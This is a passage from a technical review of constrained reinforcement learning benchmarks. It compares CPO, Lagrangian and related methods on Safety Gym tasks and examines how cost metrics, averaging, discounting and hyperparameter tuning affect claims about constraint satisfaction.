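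Comparing C-TRPO with CPO is a better test of the theory, because both use a second-order update and C-TRPO adds the stricter cost condition. C-TRPO had the lower cost on seven of the eight tasks in the 2025 paper. In the newer paper, its cost was lower on Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and PointGoal, but higher on CarButton, CarGoal and PointButton. This is some evidence that a stricter condition helps, mainly on tasks with speed limits. But after a violation, C-TRPO also keeps reducing cost until the cost reaches a stricter threshold, which may account for part of the difference.

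C3PO and P3O allow a similar comparison among first-order methods. Each C3PO update can use only 5% of the remaining slack, while a P3O update can use all of it. C3PO ended with a lower cost than P3O on all four locomotion tasks, but a much higher cost on CarButton and PointGoal. On PointGoal, P3O earned about a quarter of C3PO's reward, so its cost may have been low mostly because it rarely reached the goal.

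The methods that fit an ideal policy don't satisfy the constraint consistently either. In *CSPO*, FOCOPS finished at a cost of about 31 on both CarGoal and PointGoal. On HalfCheetah, another running task, it finished at 20 and earned 43% more reward than CSPO. CUP finished slightly over the limit on Ant, at 26.6, and further over on PointButton, at 30.1.

### Safety Gym and the case against CPO

The results that most damaged CPO's reputation come from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the forerunner of the newer benchmark. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on its 18 tasks, which combine three robots, three activities and two levels of difficulty. They ran each method with three seeds per task and a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The scores below are averages relative to unconstrained PPO.

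| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but gave up far more reward. This contradicts the 2017 experiments, in which CPO stayed closer to the limit than a Lagrangian baseline. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also did not use cost shaping, the safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had recommended.

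The gap can't come from the difference between first-order and second-order steps, because TRPO-Lagrangian also uses a second-order step. A more likely cause is how each method responds to a recurring error. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and every CPO update raises the cost by 10 more than the surrogate predicts. The cost can then settle at 35, where each update is meant to cut the cost by 10 and the error cancels the cut. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above 25, so it eventually corrects a constant error without an accurate surrogate. Later work found an underestimating critic in CPO, which could produce such an error.

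CPO's excess also depended on the robot. For the two simple robots, Point and Car, it was about 35% of the excess of PPO, which ignores cost. For Doggo, a four-legged robot with twelve controls, it was 107%. PPO-Lagrangian's excess on Doggo was only 2% of PPO's, but its reward was zero to three decimal places.

### Tasks, robots and code

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that FOCOPS, a first-order method, outperformed CPO on locomotion tasks while approximately satisfying the constraints. In 2023, Ji and colleagues tested both methods on a wider range of tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit. PCPO is a second-order method that takes a TRPO step and then projects the policy back toward the feasible set.

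| Method | Navigation (20 tasks) | Speed limits (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 |
| CUP | 9 | 0 |
| PID | 11 | 0 |
| PCPO | 11 | 0 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 13 | 1 |

Speed limits are clearly easier to satisfy than obstacle constraints, even though unconstrained PPO violates speed limits much more. Ji and colleagues link the difference to randomness. Navigation tasks place objects at random in each episode, so costs vary more and are harder to predict, while a running robot gets direct feedback about its speed at every step. The paper states that all the constrained methods met the speed limits on average, but its table shows four exceptions, the largest being TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 60 on Humanoid.

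PPO-Lagrangian has the best record on navigation, partly because some of its robots hardly did the task. It met the limit on 14 navigation tasks, but on 6 of them it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. Three of those 6 used Doggo. FOCOPS exceeded the limit on all four Doggo tasks, while CPO exceeded it on only one, so the newer results don't support the idea that CPO is especially bad with complex robots.

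The implementation can affect constraint violations as much as the algorithm does. Ji and colleagues ran their own implementations and older ones on the same tasks. On a car task with buttons, CPO's average cost was 44 in their code, 91 in OpenAI's and 82 in a third library. FOCOPS's cost was 30 in their code and 150 in the original code, which also achieved a much higher reward.

The Safety Gym result depends partly on the implementation. Over four navigation tasks, CPO's cost averaged 51 more than PPO-Lagrangian's in OpenAI's code, but only 15 more in the newer code. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark built partly on Safety Gym, argues for testing algorithms on a single platform to make comparisons reliable.

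*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a car-racing task on which every run of FOCOPS, CUP and P3O exceeded the cost limit at the first constrained level. Average costs ranged from 45 for FOCOPS to 133 for P3O. The paper does not rank the methods by safety because none of them completed even one stage of the route, and a car that barely moves can have a low cost.

### Final cost and cost during training

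A method can finish within the cost limit after exceeding it often during training. *CSPO* also counts unsafe epochs, meaning rounds of training in which the average cost exceeded the limit, but leaves out the first 30% of each run. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian both finished within the limit, with costs of 24.5 and 24.3, but each had about 122 unsafe epochs, a third of those counted. On Humanoid, FOCOPS finished over the limit and CSPO well within it, but FOCOPS had fewer unsafe epochs, 79 against 101.

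These counts are also noisy, because each epoch's average cost comes from only about 20 full-length episodes. With the standard error of 6.7 from the earlier 20-episode example, a policy with a true cost of 24.5 would appear unsafe in 47% of epochs. A method that aims exactly at the limit therefore collects many violations from noise alone. The counts also don't reflect severity, since a cost of 26 and a cost of 200 each count as one violation.

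When CPO violates the constraint, its cost typically stays slightly above the limit for a long time, whereas PPO-Lagrangian's cost tends to swing above and below it. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training both far above and far below the limit, while CPO stayed closer to it. The PID version spent less time far above the limit. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports large oscillations and frequent violations for PPO-Lagrangian. *SteinGate* (2026) finds that CPO's cost stayed near or above the limit through much of training on four tasks.

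Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025. Unlike the final cost, the cost rate includes all the harm done during training. However, they acknowledge that a run that always costs 25 has the same rate as one that alternates between 0 and 50. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies still compare only the final policy's reward and cost. *SHAPO* (2026) reports the cost rate for navigation and the total number of falls for walking robots. The total is easier to interpret if every fall does damage.

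### Averages can hide the worst cases

Most tables report a mean cost, which gives little information about individual episodes. In one evaluation in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, CPO's mean cost was 39. Only 14% of episodes exceeded the limit, but 10% exceeded it more than fourfold. Most of the excess came from a few very bad episodes, but a small excess in every episode could produce the same mean. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead reports the share of episodes that violate the constraint, which its own method reduces to below 0.5% on two tasks. This share doesn't measure how severe each violation is.

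Averaging over random seeds can also hide a bad run. *CSPO* uses the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the values before averaging the rest. This makes reward comparisons less sensitive to outliers, but in a safety test the outliers may matter most. If five runs end with costs of 20, 22, 24, 25 and 90, dropping the highest and lowest gives an average of 23.7, which is within the limit, while the ordinary mean is 36.2.

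The spread between runs is often large. In the 2025 comparison, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarButton was 39 with a spread of 41 over five seeds. CPO's cost on Ant was 25.1 with a spread of 11, which is weak evidence of a violation because the cost was only 0.1 over the limit.

### The tables and the theorems measure different costs

CPO's bound applies to the discounted cost return, but these benchmarks report the undiscounted cost of an episode. *CSPO* and Ji et al. both define the constraint on discounted cost and then report episode costs.

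At γ = 0.99, the timing of a cost makes an enormous difference. Take three robots that each spend 25 of an episode's 1,000 steps in danger:

| When the 25 unsafe steps happen | Episode cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 22 |
| Evenly spread | 25 | 2.5 |
| At the end | 25 | 0.001 |

A bound on discounted cost therefore does almost nothing to limit danger late in an episode. A limit of 25 is also looser for discounted cost than for undiscounted cost. If a robot's unsafe steps are evenly spread, the discounted limit would allow about 250 of them per episode, instead of 25.

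If we derive CPO's bound without a discount, the surrogate's error is at most about T² · ε_C times the average TV distance, for episodes of T steps and policies that differ by the same amount at every step. With T = 1,000, ε_C = 0.1 and CPO's usual trust region, this is about 7,000. If each step's cost is at most 1, an episode's total cost can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is uninformative in the benchmark's own units too.

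### Tuning on the test tasks

Researchers usually report results with settings they chose using the same tasks, or very similar ones. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warn that the results don't show each algorithm's best performance. *CSPO* sets the strength of its correction, α, to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. An automatic rule for α satisfied the constraints about as well as these values but didn't consistently earn more reward.

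PPO-Lagrangian is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the initial Lagrange multiplier. In *CSPO*, a large initial multiplier often made it too cautious, while a small one could let it violate the constraint for a long time. A comparison that tunes the new method but runs the old ones at their default settings may therefore exaggerate the new method's advantage.

Constraint violations also occur during tuning. If an engineer tries twenty settings and publishes only the safest run, the results table omits the violations from the other nineteen. Those violations do no harm in a simulator, but they would be unacceptable for a robot learning among people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that physical systems trained with Lagrangian methods often still need separate safeguards during training and after deployment.

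### What a benchmark can show about a worst-case bound

A final cost of 33 against a limit of 25 is consistent with CPO's theorem, which permits a much larger excess than this at ordinary settings. A final cost of 20 doesn't confirm the theorem, because at γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1 the bound is higher than any possible discounted cost. Even an algorithm that ignores the constraint stays below it. In the 2025 comparison, for example, unconstrained PPO had an episode cost of 976 on HalfCheetah, close to the maximum of 1,000.

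Good average behaviour on a task doesn't guarantee safety, even on that same task. If all five runs of an algorithm end safely, the chance of an unsafe run could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300 safe runs, and the result would hold only for that task and those settings.

Benchmarks could test the theory more directly by recording the predicted and actual cost of each update. Implementations already compute the predicted cost and the KL divergence, and the next batch gives an estimate of the new policy's true cost. Plotting the prediction error against the size of the update would show whether the error shrinks as fast as the theory implies. The plot could also help explain why CPO persistently exceeds the cost limit, because errors from changes in state visits, the critic and the measured starting cost respond differently to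 a shorter step.
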